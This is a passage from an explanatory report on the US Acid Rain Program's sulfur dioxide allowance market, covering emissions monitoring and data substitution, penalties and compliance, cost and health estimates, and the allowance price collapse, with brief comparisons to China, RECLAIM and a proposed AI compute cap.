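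If the outage at 92 percent availability had lasted only 8 hours, the owner would have reported 400 ppm and lost nothing.

The computer recalculates availability every hour during an outage, so a unit can fall from one tier to the next while its monitor is still broken. Even a unit with a perfect record would drop below 80 percent availability after 73 days of continuous operation without valid readings. From then on, its owner would have to report the maximum potential concentration for every hour.

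A dishonest operator might try to exploit the top tier by switching the monitor off for a few dirty hours and reporting values from the cleaner hours on either side. The temptation would be greatest when the scrubber was also off. Part 75 prevents this by requiring the owner of a unit with a scrubber to have operating records showing that the scrubber was working properly during the gap. Without those records, the owner must report the maximum potential concentration, even if the monitor has an excellent record. If the owner has them, the substitute values in the two lowest tiers are lower because they reflect what the unit emits with its scrubber running.

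EPA warns owners that saving money on backup equipment may cost them more in allowances later. The 30 extra tons in the example would cost $7,500 at $250 per allowance, but only $150 at $5, the highest winning bid in the 2014 auction. At the lower price, an owner would have little financial reason to hurry the repair.

### The Limestone plant in 2025

NRG Energy's Limestone plant in East Texas reported about 4,500 tons of sulfur dioxide in 2024 and about 17,000 tons in 2025. An NRG spokesperson told Reilly that the data were inaccurate. He said a monitoring system had broken down and EPA's substitution rules had led the plant to report more than it emitted.

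Reilly cites no independent check of this explanation, and NRG has an obvious interest in it. But the rule could produce an increase of that size. If a scrubber removes 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, the maximum potential concentration can be ten times the true one. A plant that had to report ten times its real emissions for about 16 weeks would nearly quadruple its reported total for the year.

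If NRG is right, as much as 12,500 tons of the increase was never emitted, which would be more than a tenth of the rise that coal-fired plants reported nationwide in 2025. High substitute values keep total emissions under the cap, because the owner gives up allowances for tons the plant did not emit. But they make the data less useful for determining how much a plant emitted.

### Stack monitors in China

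It is hard to tell from the American experience alone how much the monitoring mattered, because nearly all the large coal-fired plants had monitors when the market opened, leaving no similar group without them for comparison. China's power plants offer a different comparison, because they had stack monitors but much weaker rules about the data.

From July 1, 2014, existing Chinese coal plants had to meet tighter limits on the concentration of sulfur dioxide in their stack gas. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic meter to 200 in most places, and to 50 in "key regions", which were heavily polluted and densely populated areas such as those around Beijing and Shanghai. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from the plants' monitors with what a NASA satellite detected overhead.

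The researchers collected hourly monitor data from 256 plants in four provinces, from November 2013 to July 2016. To compare the monitor data with satellite readings, they used 35 relatively isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the power plant capacity within 35 kilometers, so that the satellite would mostly pick up that plant's emissions. They then estimated how the monitor and satellite readings changed after the deadline, allowing for the season, the weather and differences between plants.

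| Region | New limit (mg per cubic meter) | Change on stack monitors | Change seen by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −32.5% | −20.8% |
| Key regions | 50 | −50.9% | +0.4% |

These figures are changes in logarithms, which overstate large falls, so the 50.9 percent is an actual fall of about 40 percent. The satellite also picks up other sources nearby, so the two columns need not match exactly. Among plants with at least 70 percent of the surrounding capacity, the two measures nearly matched in the other regions, at about 27 percent each. In the key regions, the monitors showed a large drop that was absent from the satellite data.

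One explanation is that plant managers falsified readings or left out bad ones. Karplus and colleagues found a pattern in the missing data that suggests this. Some plants stopped reporting data for an average of 19 days, saying their pollution controls were not working properly. In the key regions, the readings after such a gap were much closer to the new limit or below it, but elsewhere the gaps made little difference. Under Part 75, high substitute values would have filled a gap that long.

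Some of the difference may have a more innocent explanation. Plants could have shifted production to dirtier units without monitors, which would have left the recorded data accurate but incomplete. The researchers found no sign that nearby factories had increased their emissions enough to hide a real drop. However, the sample from the key regions is small, and the satellite estimate is imprecise enough to have missed a real fall of nearly 20 percent. Cheating was also far from universal, since plants' own monitors in the key regions recorded them meeting the new limit only about half the time after the deadline.

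China reduced its pollution despite weak emissions data. *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter*, a study of satellite data, found that China's controls had eliminated about 80 percent of the sulfur dioxide its coal would otherwise have released.

The comparison with the United States is imperfect, because these Chinese plants faced fixed limits on concentration and had no allowances to trade. A Chinese manager whose reading was just over the limit could avoid a violation by altering it slightly, whereas an American owner who did the same would save only a few allowances. Still, both countries used the same kind of instrument, so the instrument alone does not prevent falsification. Karplus and colleagues suggest that China require monitors on every operating boiler and readings for every hour of operation, much as Part 75 already required of American coal plants. They also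 want tougher penalties for false data. In China these had historically been lower than the penalties for exceeding the emissions limit, so a manager who expected to exceed it had less to lose by faking the readings.

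## Why did almost every plant comply?

An owner whose account holds too few allowances on March 1 must pay the excess emissions penalty, a fixed sum for every uncovered ton, and surrender one allowance for each of those tons, normally from the next year's supply. Part 77 of the federal regulations, reprinted in J. J. Keller (2025), sets the terms of both.

### What a shortfall costs

Owners must pay the penalty "without demand". EPA does not have to send a bill, win a court case or show that anyone was careless. Payment is due by July 1 of the following year, or within 30 days of EPA's notice that it has finished the year's deductions, if that is earlier. The formula is:

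penalty = $2,000 × inflation factor × excess tons

Congress set the penalty at $2,000 a ton in 1990 and tied it to consumer prices. EPA's notice in the Federal Register (2025) puts the inflation factor for 2026 at 2.6001, which makes the penalty $5,200 a ton. An owner who is 100 tons short in 2026 will owe about $520,000, plus 100 allowances. Without the inflation factor, the penalty would be $200,000, which buys less than 40 percent of what it did in 1990.

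The surrender rule protects the cap because owners lose allowances for their extra tons, which reduces what they may emit later. If they only had to pay a fine, they could emit as much as they liked at $5,200 a ton. The owner has 60 days after the end of the year to send EPA a plan for the surrender, and each day of delay is a separate violation. If no acceptable plan arrives, EPA takes the allowances from the next year's supply. An owner can postpone the surrender by showing that it would interfere with the reliability of the electricity supply. The fine has a narrower exception, for emissions that officials authorized under the Clean Air Act's energy emergency provision, according to OpenJurist's copy of the statute, *42 USC 7651j*.

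The designated representative is responsible for both the plant's emissions data and its allowances. According to J. J. Keller, this person must certify every year, after "reasonable inquiry" of the people running the plant, whether each unit held enough allowances. The representative signs under a statement that mentions fines and imprisonment for false information, so a company that wants to hide a shortfall needs a particular employee to lie in writing.

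An owner who pays the fine is still liable, because Part 77 preserves the Clean Air Act's other remedies for the same violation. Each excess ton counts as a separate violation. The 1990 law allowed civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day, since raised for inflation, and made it a crime to break the rules knowingly or to falsify monitoring data. Private citizens can also sue.

### The compliance record

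Every utility in the program held enough allowances in 1995 and 1996, and the Environmental Law Institute notes that no enforcement action was needed. The only fine it mentions went to a utility that was late in testing its monitors. It also reports that fewer than 100 EPA employees ran the program, which was possible partly because they had few decisions to make about individual plants.

A few shortfalls appeared in Phase II, when the program covered many more units. Six units came up short in 2000 (EPA, *Acid Rain Program*, 2001), two in 2001 (EPA, *Acid Rain Program 2001 Progress Report*, 2002), one in 2003 (EPA, *Acid Rain Program 2003 Progress Report*, 2004), four in 2004 (EPA, *Acid Rain Program 2004 Progress Report*, 2005), and none in 2005 (EPA, *Acid Rain Program 2005 Progress Report*, 2006).

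| Year | Units covered | Units short | Tons short | Fine per ton | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,262 | 6 | 54 | $2,682 | $144,828 |
| 2001 | 2,792 | 2 | 11 | $2,774 | $30,514 |
| 2003 | 3,497 | 1 | 14 | $2,900 | about $40,000 |
| 2004 | 3,391 | 4 | 465 | $2,963 | about $1.4 million |
| 2005 | 3,456 | 0 | 0 | $3,042 | $0 |

In these five years the plants emitted about 53 million tons and lacked allowances for 544 of them, or roughly one ton in 97,000. The year-end count doesn't include every violation. Before the 2001 count, EPA also collected 921 allowances through a separate enforcement action.

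EPA's compliance summaries do not explain the shortfalls, and Part 77 requires an explanation only from owners who were also short the year before. The amounts suggest that the shortfalls were mistakes. In 2000 the owners could have bought the 54 allowances they lacked for less than $8,400, even at that year's highest price. Instead they paid $144,828 in penalties and also lost 54 allowances. Allowances were plentiful, since more than 10 million were left over after EPA settled the accounts.

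One likely mistake was leaving allowances in the wrong account. At the time, EPA checked each unit separately, so a company could have plenty of allowances overall and still be short at one boiler. EPA amended its rules in 2005 and now checks the plant as a whole, which makes this error less likely.

EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) reports 100 percent compliance for 2021, and EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023) reports the same for 2022. By then compliance was easy. Plants emitted 852,000 tons in 2022, according to EPA's *2022 Progress Report At A Glance*, less than a tenth of the 8.95 million tons the cap allowed.

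These rates compare allowances with the emissions that owners reported. If owners had falsified their readings, as some Chinese plant managers appear to have done, compliance would still have looked perfect. Measurements of the outside air offer a partial check. EPA found that average sulfur dioxide concentrations at 334 monitoring sites fell by 49 percent between 1990 and 2004, while reported power plant emissions fell by 34 percent. The largest one-year drop in concentrations, 21 percent, came between 1994 and 1995, when the program began, which fits the timing of the cuts that plants reported. Factories and other sources were also cutting their emissions, so some underreporting by power plants could have gone unnoticed.

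### The deterrence condition

A penalty deters someone who weighs costs and benefits if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

A plant owner who leaves a ton of emissions uncovered gains only what it would have cost to cover it, which is at most the price of one allowance as long as allowances are for sale. Profits from selling the extra electricity are not part of this gain, because the owner could have bought the allowance and earned the same profits legally.

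Many utilities had even less to gain from cheating. The Environmental Law Institute reported in 1997 that every state except Connecticut passed the costs and savings from allowances on to electricity customers. A utility that cheated would have taken the legal risk, while much of the money went to its customers.

An owner who reports emissions honestly but holds too few allowances is almost certain to be caught, because EPA only has to compare the reported emissions with the allowances. Hiding emissions is harder to detect, but the owner has to produce false hourly readings for years and get them past the monitor tests and EPA's audits.

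The table shows how high the chance of detection had to be at different allowance prices. It assumes that an owner who gets caught must pay the fine and supply the missing allowance at the same price.

| Date | Allowance price | Fine per ton | Fine divided by price | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | about $100 | $2,000, before inflation | 20 | 5% |
| 2000 | $130 to $155 | $2,682 | 17 to 21 | about 5% |
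| End of 2005 | about $1,550 | $3,042 | 2 | 34% |
| 2026 | $0.02 | $5,200 | 260,000 | less than 0.001% |

At the end of 2005, an owner who hid a ton of emissions would save $1,550. If caught, the owner would lose $4,592, made up of a $3,042 penalty and an allowance worth $1,550. Cheating would lose money on average if the chance of detection was above about 34 percent (1,550 ÷ 4,592). The threat of prosecution lowered that threshold further. In the late 1990s, a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught was enough to make cheating unprofitable.

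The price in the last row comes from 2024, when EPA auctioned 250,000 allowances for $5,000 in total. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) reports that nobody bid at the March 2026 auction. The fine still exists, but allowances are now so cheap that owners have almost nothing to gain by risking it.

### Were allowances simply too cheap to cheat over?

Plants may have complied more because allowances were cheap than because of the penalty. By the start of 2000, owners had banked 11.6 million allowances, enough to cover more than a full year's emissions. The price stayed mostly below $200 until the end of 2003. With compliance this easy, a much weaker penalty might have worked just as well.

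The price increase of 2004 and 2005 is a partial test of whether plants complied only because allowances were cheap. Expectations of stricter federal rules pushed the price from about $215 at the start of 2004 to $700 at the end of that year and about $1,550 by the end of 2005. If low prices had been the only reason for compliance, shortfalls should have become more common. Four units did fall short in 2004, by more tons than in the other years in the table combined, but none did in 2005, when allowances cost far more.

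Almost every plant still complied when allowances reached $1,550, which is good evidence that compliance did not depend on a price of $100 or $200. It is weaker evidence about what happens when allowances run out. Owners still had 6.2 million allowances left after covering their 2005 emissions, so anyone who was short could find a seller. The fine was also about twice the price of an allowance, even at $1,550. The Acid Rain Program has never faced a year in which allowances were scarce and cost more than the fine.

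### RECLAIM in 2000 and 2001

A market in Los Angeles did face such a year. In 1994 the region's air quality regulator opened the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, which capped nitrogen oxides and sulfur oxides from several hundred refineries, factories and power plants. Each facility received credits for its emissions and could trade them. Unlike the Acid Rain Program's allowances, the credits expired after a year, so owners could not build up a surplus for emergencies.

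During California's electricity crisis in 2000, old gas-fired plants around Los Angeles had to run much more than planned. Many lacked controls for nitrogen oxides because credits had been cheap, and installing the controls would take more than a few months. The price of a credit for one ton of nitrogen oxides rose from roughly $4,000 in 1999 to an average of more than $40,000 in 2000. Total emissions exceeded that year's credits by more than a tenth, and power plants produced most of the excess. One power company, AES, agreed to pay a $17 million penalty. In May 2001 the regulator took the large power plants out of the market. It ordered them to install controls and let them pay $15,000 a ton for emissions they could not cover.

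The regulator knew which plants had exceeded their limits, so detection was not the problem. Complying had become more expensive. The Acid Rain Program's fine of $2,682 a ton would have been less than 7 percent of the price of a credit in Los Angeles that year.

A surrender rule, which makes owners give up a credit next year for each one they lack this year, would have helped, but perhaps not enough. Owners would still save money by falling short if the fine plus next year's credit cost less than this year's credit. In Los Angeles, credits for later years were much cheaper than credits for 2000, so a plant owner could have saved money by paying the fine and surrendering a later credit.

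RECLAIM is an imperfect test of the Acid Rain Program's penalty. Its rules deducted excess emissions from a facility's later credits, but they set no fixed fine per ton, and the regulator had to pursue violators case by case. State officials also badly wanted the plants to keep running, to prevent blackouts. Some owners may have been unable to find credits at any price, which would have left shutting down as their only legal choice. Still, RECLAIM shows that good monitoring and a record of compliance when credits are cheap do not guarantee compliance once the price rises far enough.

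The doubt about cheap allowances is partly right, because the fine worked by being well above the allowance price, which the bank of spare allowances helped keep low. The Environmental Law Institute advises setting a penalty above the highest estimate of what compliance will cost. Congress did so, since the early Phase II forecasts that EPA cites ran from $500 to $1,000 a ton. But a forecast made before the Los Angeles market opened would probably not have included the tenfold price rise that occurred there in a single year. A fine set at several times the current price would keep up with such a rise, but it would be heaviest in the years when owners had the most trouble complying.

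## Did the program cost less than predicted, and was trading the reason?

The Acid Rain Program cost far less than EPA and the power industry had predicted. Officials often credited trading, but cheaper coal and the freedom to choose how to cut emissions probably mattered at least as much.

### Forecasts and actual costs

While Congress was debating the law, EPA hired the consulting firm ICF Resources to forecast what it would cost with trading. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) gives these forecasts in 1995 dollars, and the table compares them with later estimates. The last column shows the cost of avoiding the last ton, which should roughly equal the price of an allowance.

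| Estimate | Date | Annual cost under the full cap | Cost of the last ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 1989 | $2.7 to $6.2 billion | |
| EPA | 1990 | $2.3 to $5.9 billion | $579 to $760 |
| Power industry | 1990 | | $1,500 |
| Electric Power Research Institute | 1998 | $1.7 billion | |
| Resources for the Future | 1998 | $1.1 billion | |
| Carlson and colleagues | 2000 | $1.04 billion | $291 |

The two 1998 figures come from Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), who put EPA's 1990 forecast at $6.1 billion. That is near the top of EPA's range, so it makes the fall in cost look larger than a mid-range forecast would. The two lowest estimates may not be independent, because two of Carlson's co-authors worked at Resources for the Future, a think tank. The industry's figure of $1,500 comes from a 1997 speech by EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, who was arguing that industry exaggerates the cost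 of regulation.

In the program's first two years, when it covered only the dirtiest plants, owners spent an estimated $832 million and then $910 million, according to Carlson and colleagues. A survey of the industry put the first year's cost at $728 million. Allowance prices were also low. *A Review of Markets for Clean Air* (Cramton 2000) reports that they started at about $140 in 1993, fell to about $65 in 1996 and rose to about $200 in 1998.

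Browner and Janet Yellen, then President Clinton's chief economic adviser, both cited the gap between the forecasts and the market price of about $100 as evidence that trading worked. Carlson and colleagues find two problems with this argument. First, the forecasts were mostly for Phase II, when allowances would be scarcer, so they need discounting before they can be compared with a 1997 price. At 6 percent interest, an allowance worth $579 to $760 in 2010 would have been worth about $270 to $360 in 1997. The actual price was still only about a third of that, but the gap is much smaller than the one between $100 and $1,500. Second, a low price shows only that the forecasts were too high, not why they were too high.

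To find out why, the researchers recalculated the cost of the program using 1989 coal prices and technology. The annual cost rose from $1.04 billion to $1.90 billion and the cost of the last ton from $291 to $560, close to the bottom of EPA's 1990 range. They identify several reasons for the rest of the gap:

- Plants were already getting cleaner. By 1993 their emission rates had fallen so much that meeting the cap required about 2 million fewer tons of cuts than it had seemed to in 1989.
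- EPA expected owners to add scrubbers to 37 existing units, but they added only 28.
- The cost of scrubbing fell by half, which EPA had not foreseen.

One change tended to raise costs instead. The forecasters had estimated emissions from fuel records, but in 1995 the stack monitors gave totals about 7 percent higher. This made the cap about 7 percent tighter in practice than on paper, yet the program still cost less than predicted.

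### What other rules would have cost

To measure how much trading saved, economists have to estimate what a different rule would have cost for about the same emissions. Carlson and colleagues used plant records from 1985 to 1994 to estimate what each unit would have to spend to switch to cleaner coal. They calculated the lowest cost of meeting the cap in 2010 and compared it with the cost of two alternatives. One was a uniform standard, which limits every unit to the same emissions per unit of heat but lets its owner choose how to comply. The other was a requirement to install scrubbers.

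| Rule | Annual cost in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Forced scrubbing | $2.6 billion |
| Uniform standard | $1.82 billion |
| Ideal trading | $1.04 billion |

Trading saves about $1.6 billion a year, or 60 percent, compared with requiring scrubbers. But half of that saving comes from letting owners choose how to cut emissions, which a uniform standard would also have done. Trading itself saves the other half, $784 million, or 43 percent of the cost of the uniform standard. This estimate is probably a little too high because, as the researchers note, emissions would have been somewhat lower under the uniform standard.

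Their figure also assumes that owners find every worthwhile trade. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, looked instead at what owners did in 2002. They studied 761 older coal-fired units and modeled each as having 72 options, which were 36 coal purchases, each with or without a scrubber. From the owners' actual choices, they inferred costs that have no listed price, such as adapting a boiler to different coal. They then removed the allowance price from the model and imposed a uniform standard, set to produce the same total emissions.

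The uniform standard would have cost about $200 million more than the program did, so the program saved roughly 20 percent. The researchers give two reasons why the saving is so much less than $784 million. First, these units emitted 40 percent more than their own allowances for 2002 permitted, and a looser limit leaves less to gain from trading. Their owners covered about two-thirds of the excess with allowances from other units and the rest with banked ones. Second, some owners made expensive choices, such as installing scrubbers on 14 of the units after 1995 at a cost of $247 to $1,702 per ton removed, when an allowance cost about $160. The researchers consider their estimate a lower bound, partly because it covers a single year and so leaves out the benefits of banking.

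*Markets for Clean Air* (2000), by Denny Ellerman and four other economists, including Joskow and Schmalensee, gives a much larger estimate. According to Cramton, the book estimates that trading would save $20 billion over 13 years, while owners would spend $16 billion on cuts, a saving of 55 percent. This is relative to a rule that limited each unit to its own allowances, with no trading or banking, which Cramton calls "a bit of a straw man". A real regulator might at least have let a company average emissions across its own boilers.

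Chan, Stavins and colleagues report that estimates of the saving run from 15 to 90 percent. They draw on *Markets for Clean Air*, *What Did the Market Buy?* by the economist Nathaniel Keohane, and Carlson's study. The range is wide mainly because researchers compare the program with different rules and in different years, and some study an ideal market while others study the real one.

Almost any program can look cheap next to a rigid enough alternative. A 1983 bill in Congress would have required scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants, and studies at the time estimated that it would cost $7.9 billion to $11.5 billion a year. A program that costs $1.04 billion a year looks 87 to 91 percent cheaper, but much of that difference would come from comparing an old forecast with an estimate made after coal and scrubbers had become cheaper.

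### How much companies traded

The market saved little or nothing at first. Carlson and colleagues estimate that the cuts in 1995 would have cost $552 million with ideal trading and $802 million under a uniform standard. Owners actually spent $832 million, more than either. In 1996 they spent $133 million more than a uniform standard would have cost. The result for 1995 is close, since the industry survey's figure of $728 million would make the program slightly cheaper than a uniform standard.

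The researchers do not find this alarming. Utilities still had coal contracts to finish and had never managed an asset like an allowance. State regulators also discouraged trading. Some approved spending on scrubbers in advance to protect local mining jobs. Many did not let a utility recover the cost of an allowance from its customers until it had used the allowance.

Trading between companies grew, but early on, companies mostly moved allowances between their own units. Cramton reports that these internal transfers met about 75 percent of companies' demand for allowances. Only one utility relied heavily on buying them from others. Internal transfers save money too, but a rule that let each company average its emissions could have produced many of the same savings without a market. Cramton argues that the outside market still mattered because it gave every company a price to compare with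 its own costs.

By 2002 companies seem to have been using the market price of allowances in their decisions. Chan, Chupp and colleagues found that owners chose their coal and equipment as if each ton of emissions cost them about $164, close to the market price of $150 to $200 in those years.

There is also good evidence that companies planned ahead. In 2000 the Phase I units received 56 percent fewer allowances than the year before, yet their emissions fell by only 8 percent. *Lessons from Phase 2 Compliance with the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman 2003) explains that their owners had begun to use the allowances they banked in Phase I. Economic theory predicts this pattern when owners spread their cuts over time to keep costs down. But *Markets for Clean Air* attributes only $1.4 billion of the $20 billion saved to banking.

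Letting owners bring units into Phase I early weakened the cap, because many of those units were going to emit less than their allowances anyway. Cramton reports that this raised total emissions by 1 to 2 million tons.

### Cheap coal from Wyoming and Montana

The Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, has some of the cheapest and lowest-sulfur coal in the United States. But most coal-fired power plants are along or east of the Mississippi, so the cost of using this coal depends heavily on rail freight. A federal commission used to set the rates. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own prices and sign private contracts with customers. Schmalensee and Stavins report that the average cost of shipping the coal to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993.

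By the early 2000s this coal was the cheapest available to many plants. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimate the average price of coal delivered to power plants, in 1995 dollars per mmBtu of heat:

| Coal | Midwest | Northeast |
|---|---|---|
| Powder River Basin (low sulfur) | $0.97 | $1.35 |
| Northern Appalachia (high sulfur) | $1.16 | $1.12 |
| Illinois Basin (high sulfur) | $1.32 | $1.61 |

A Midwestern plant could cut its emissions and pay less for coal, while a Northeastern plant had to pay more for cleaner coal. These prices exclude the cost of adapting a boiler built for other coal. That cost averaged about $0.48 per mmBtu but varied widely, and engineers found cheaper ways to adapt the boilers.

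Carlson and colleagues calculated how all this affected a typical Phase I unit. In 1985 it would have cost the unit about $360 to avoid one more ton. Cutting its emissions from 27,000 to 21,000 tons would normally have used up the cheapest options and raised that cost to $540. Instead the cost fell to about half its 1985 level. Coal prices account for about 80 percent of the drop in the unit's cost curve and better technology for the rest.

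Emissions from the plants in the program had been falling for years before it began, mainly because they were burning more western coal. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about one-third of the early reductions to rail deregulation and two-thirds to the program. The timing supports giving the program the larger share. Freight rates fell gradually, but emissions from Phase I units dropped much more sharply in 1995, the first year owners needed an allowance for every ton, than in any earlier year. Ellerman writes that "there simply is no other explanation" for this drop than the new law. He also points out that owners had plenty of allowances in 1995, so they did not have to cut emissions so quickly.

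Of the 263 units that had to join in Phase I, 52 percent mainly switched to cleaner coal or blended it with their existing fuel, and produced 59 percent of the cuts. About 10 percent installed scrubbers and produced 28 percent. Another 32 percent combined cleaner coal with extra allowances, but produced only 9 percent of the cuts. A few units closed or used other methods.

A uniform standard would also have let owners switch coal. A rule requiring scrubbers would have prevented them from saving money this way, and such a rule was a realistic alternative, since federal rules already required scrubbers at most new coal plants. But trading made medium-sulfur coal more useful than it would have been under a uniform standard. Suppose a plant could cheaply get coal that produced 1.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per mmBtu. Under a uniform limit of 1.2 pounds, the owner could burn it only with a scrubber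 or by mixing in cleaner coal. With trading, the owner could burn it and buy allowances for the extra 0.3 pounds. Chan, Stavins and colleagues report that mines began producing more medium-sulfur coal.

Cheap freight may also have reduced the gains from trade, which depend on differences between plants' costs. Carlson and colleagues argue that cheaper freight made those costs more alike, and that this explains why their estimate of the savings is well below a 1994 government forecast of $3.1 billion a year. Their own figures support this argument only weakly, because with 1989 coal prices and technology, trading would have saved about $770 million a year, nearly the same as the $784 million in their main estimate.

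### Did trading lead to better technology?

A cap gives owners a reason to keep improving their equipment. Suppose a unit would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber, and the law requires it to remove 90 percent. The owner gains nothing by removing 95 percent. Under a cap, removing the extra 5,000 tons frees 5,000 allowances, worth $750,000 a year at $150 each.

Burtraw and Swift (1996) thought that market forces had driven innovation and investment in the program's early years. David Popp tested this idea with scrubber patents in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003). Before 1990, new plants had to install scrubbers. Popp found that patents from that period made scrubbers cheaper to run but did little to help them remove more sulfur, while patents from the 1990s improved removal. This fits the example above, since owners could now profit from removing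 more than the law required.

But the number of scrubber patents peaked before trading began. Margaret Taylor, an environmental policy researcher, found in *Innovation under Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2012) that inventors patented less in the first years of trading than they had before. Allowances were cheaper than forecasters had expected, so a better scrubber was worth less to its owner. Popp's and Taylor's findings are compatible, because trading may have encouraged inventions that were more useful while low allowance prices discouraged inventors overall.

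Some of the most valuable improvements, such as better ways to blend coal, probably never appeared in scrubber patents. Carlson and colleagues suggest that some of these might not have happened under a uniform standard. If so, their estimate of what trading saved is too low.

### The health benefits

Congress passed the law mainly to protect lakes and forests, and some economists then expected the benefits to roughly equal the costs. Schmalensee and Stavins report later estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, against $0.5 billion to $2 billion in costs. More than 95 percent of the benefits come from people breathing fewer fine sulfate particles, which the law did not target. Most of the evidence that these particles kill people appeared in the decade after the law passed. Lakes and forests have benefited much less, because they recover from acid more slowly than scientists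 had expected.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the value economists assign to preventing a death. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimated that the sulfur dioxide plants still emitted in 2002 caused $120 billion in damage if preventing a death is worth $6 million, but $46 billion if it is worth $2 million. Reducing the lowest benefit estimate by the same proportion would still leave about $23 billion a year, more than ten times the highest cost estimate.

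These benefits came from lower emissions, and a uniform standard with the same total emissions would have produced nearly all of them. Trading affected health mainly by changing where the emissions came from.

### Where trading moved the pollution

A ton of sulfur dioxide does more harm upwind of Philadelphia than in rural Wyoming, but an allowance covers one ton in either place. Chan, Chupp and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch in two ways, with a model that traces each plant's emissions to the people who breathe them.

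They first compared the program with the uniform standard for the same 761 units. The program did slightly less harm, by $170 million, or about 25 fewer deaths in 2002. Under both, most of the pollution reached densely populated areas.

They then compared what every unit in the program emitted with what it would have emitted had it used exactly its own allowances, including any it had taken from its bank. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases, but trading increased the harm by $2.1 billion, or about 386 deaths. That was 1.8 percent of all the damage from these plants. The increase ranges from about $750 million to $3.4 billion, depending on the value assigned to preventing a death and how dangerous the particles are assumed to be.

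Western plants could get low-sulfur coal cheaply, so they tended to have allowances to sell. Many plants in the East were far from that coal and bought allowances instead. More people live near the eastern plants, so cutting emissions was most expensive where it would have helped the most people.

The researchers warn against subtracting the $2.1 billion from the $200 million saving to conclude that trading did more harm than good, because the two figures cover different sets of plants and different alternatives. The $2.1 billion comparison also assumes, unrealistically, that clean plants would pollute up to their full allowance. Many would have stayed cleaner, so a ban on trading would probably have reduced total emissions as well as moving them, at a higher cost.

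Trading left eastern plants emitting more than their own allowances would have permitted, but this does not mean that pollution in the East rose after 1990. The largest cuts happened in the Midwest, where the dirtiest plants were. Ellerman found that 23 of the 30 scrubbers that owners added to existing units because of the law were there. Congress could have reduced the extra eastern emissions by requiring more allowances for each ton emitted in places where it does more harm.

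### How much credit belongs to trading?

Carlson and colleagues estimate that cheaper coal and better technology saved about $860 million a year compared with 1989. They put the savings from letting owners choose their own method, instead of forcing them to install scrubbers, at about $780 million a year, and the potential savings from trading at another $784 million a year.

Trading probably deserves the smallest share of the credit, because the estimate of its savings assumes an ideal market. It saved little or nothing in 1995 and 1996, and the best estimate for 2002 is about $200 million. The saving from flexibility is more certain, since many owners did switch to different coal. The cheaper coal was luck for the program, because Congress had deregulated the railroads for other reasons, and the size of the health benefits was also luck.

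These estimates may miss the most important effect of trading, because they assume Congress would have demanded the same cuts under any rule. President Bush's advisers offered him cuts of 6, 8 or 10 million tons, and he chose the largest. Chan, Stavins and colleagues think neither he nor Congress would have supported a cut of 10 million tons without trading. If the cut would otherwise have been 8 million tons, trading was responsible for about a fifth of the reduction. A fifth of even the lowest estimate of the program's benefits is nearly $12 billion a year, many times what trading saved. But the claim that the larger cut depended on trading is hard to test, and it rests partly on the memories of people who helped design the program.

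Supporters of a compute cap could also argue that trading would win support for a stricter limit, but they cannot count on the same kind of luck. Cheap western coal let power plants produce the same electricity with less pollution. The nearest equivalent in AI is more efficient algorithms, which would let developers build more powerful models without exceeding the cap.

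## Why did the allowance market collapse?

The price of an allowance fell from nearly $1,600 at the start of 2006 to 56 cents in 2012. Congress had fixed the cap in 1990, and EPA had no power to lower it when evidence grew that fine particles from sulfur dioxide were killing people. EPA tried to get around this with a rule under another part of the Clean Air Act, but a court struck it down. The replacement rule left power plant owners with little use for the national allowances. The collapse was not caused by cheating or by buyers and sellers failing to find each other.

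The table shows the lowest winning bid each spring for allowances that owners could use right away. For all but three years, the figures come from EPA's annual results, beginning with *2003 SO2 Allowance Auction*. The 2008 price comes from O'Grady's *EPA auctions SO2 allowances for $65.8 mln*, and the 2011 price from Evolution Markets' *2011 EPA SO2 Allowance Auction Results*. The 2009 figure, from Schmalensee and Stavins, is the average winning bid, so the lowest was probably a little less.

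| Auction | Price | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $171.80 | EPA has not yet proposed a tighter rule |
| 2004 | $260 | EPA has proposed one |
| 2005 | $690 | EPA completes the rule |
| 2006 | $860.07 | The price is already falling from its peak |
| 2007 | $433.25 | Owners are installing scrubbers |
| 2008 | $380.01 | The court is about to rule |
| 2009 | about $70 (average) | The court has ruled against EPA |
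| 2010 | $36.20 | EPA is working on a replacement |
| 2011 | $2.00 | EPA has proposed a limit for each state |
| 2012 | $0.56 | EPA has completed the new rule, but a court has suspended it |
| 2025 | $0.01 | One bidder takes everything |
| 2026 | no bids | |

### A cap that EPA could not change

By the late 1990s, according to Schmalensee and Stavins, it was clear that power plants would have to cut their emissions well below the 1990 cap to protect public health. Low allowance prices also suggested that further cuts would be cheap. But Title IV did not let EPA change the cap in response to new information about benefits or costs.

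Changing the cap required a new law. In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed the Clear Skies Act, which would have tightened it greatly. Allowance prices hardly reacted, which suggests that traders did not expect the bill to pass. The bill died in committee in March 2005.

### The 2005 rule and the price spike

In late 2003, EPA had already proposed another approach, the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which it completed in 2005. The rule covered 28 states and the District of Columbia and was meant to reduce pollution that crosses state lines. It would have cut sulfur dioxide from power plants in the eastern United States by about 70 percent from 2003 levels.

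EPA could not reduce the number of allowances, so it reduced the emissions each one would cover. According to *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's opinion on the rule, owners in the new market would have to give up two allowances per ton emitted from 2010. From 2015 the states' budgets would fall to 35 percent of their allowances, or about 2.86 allowances per ton. (The opinion prints 2.68, probably by mistake.) An owner who received 10,000 allowances a year could emit 5,000 tons in 2010 and about 3,500 in 2015.

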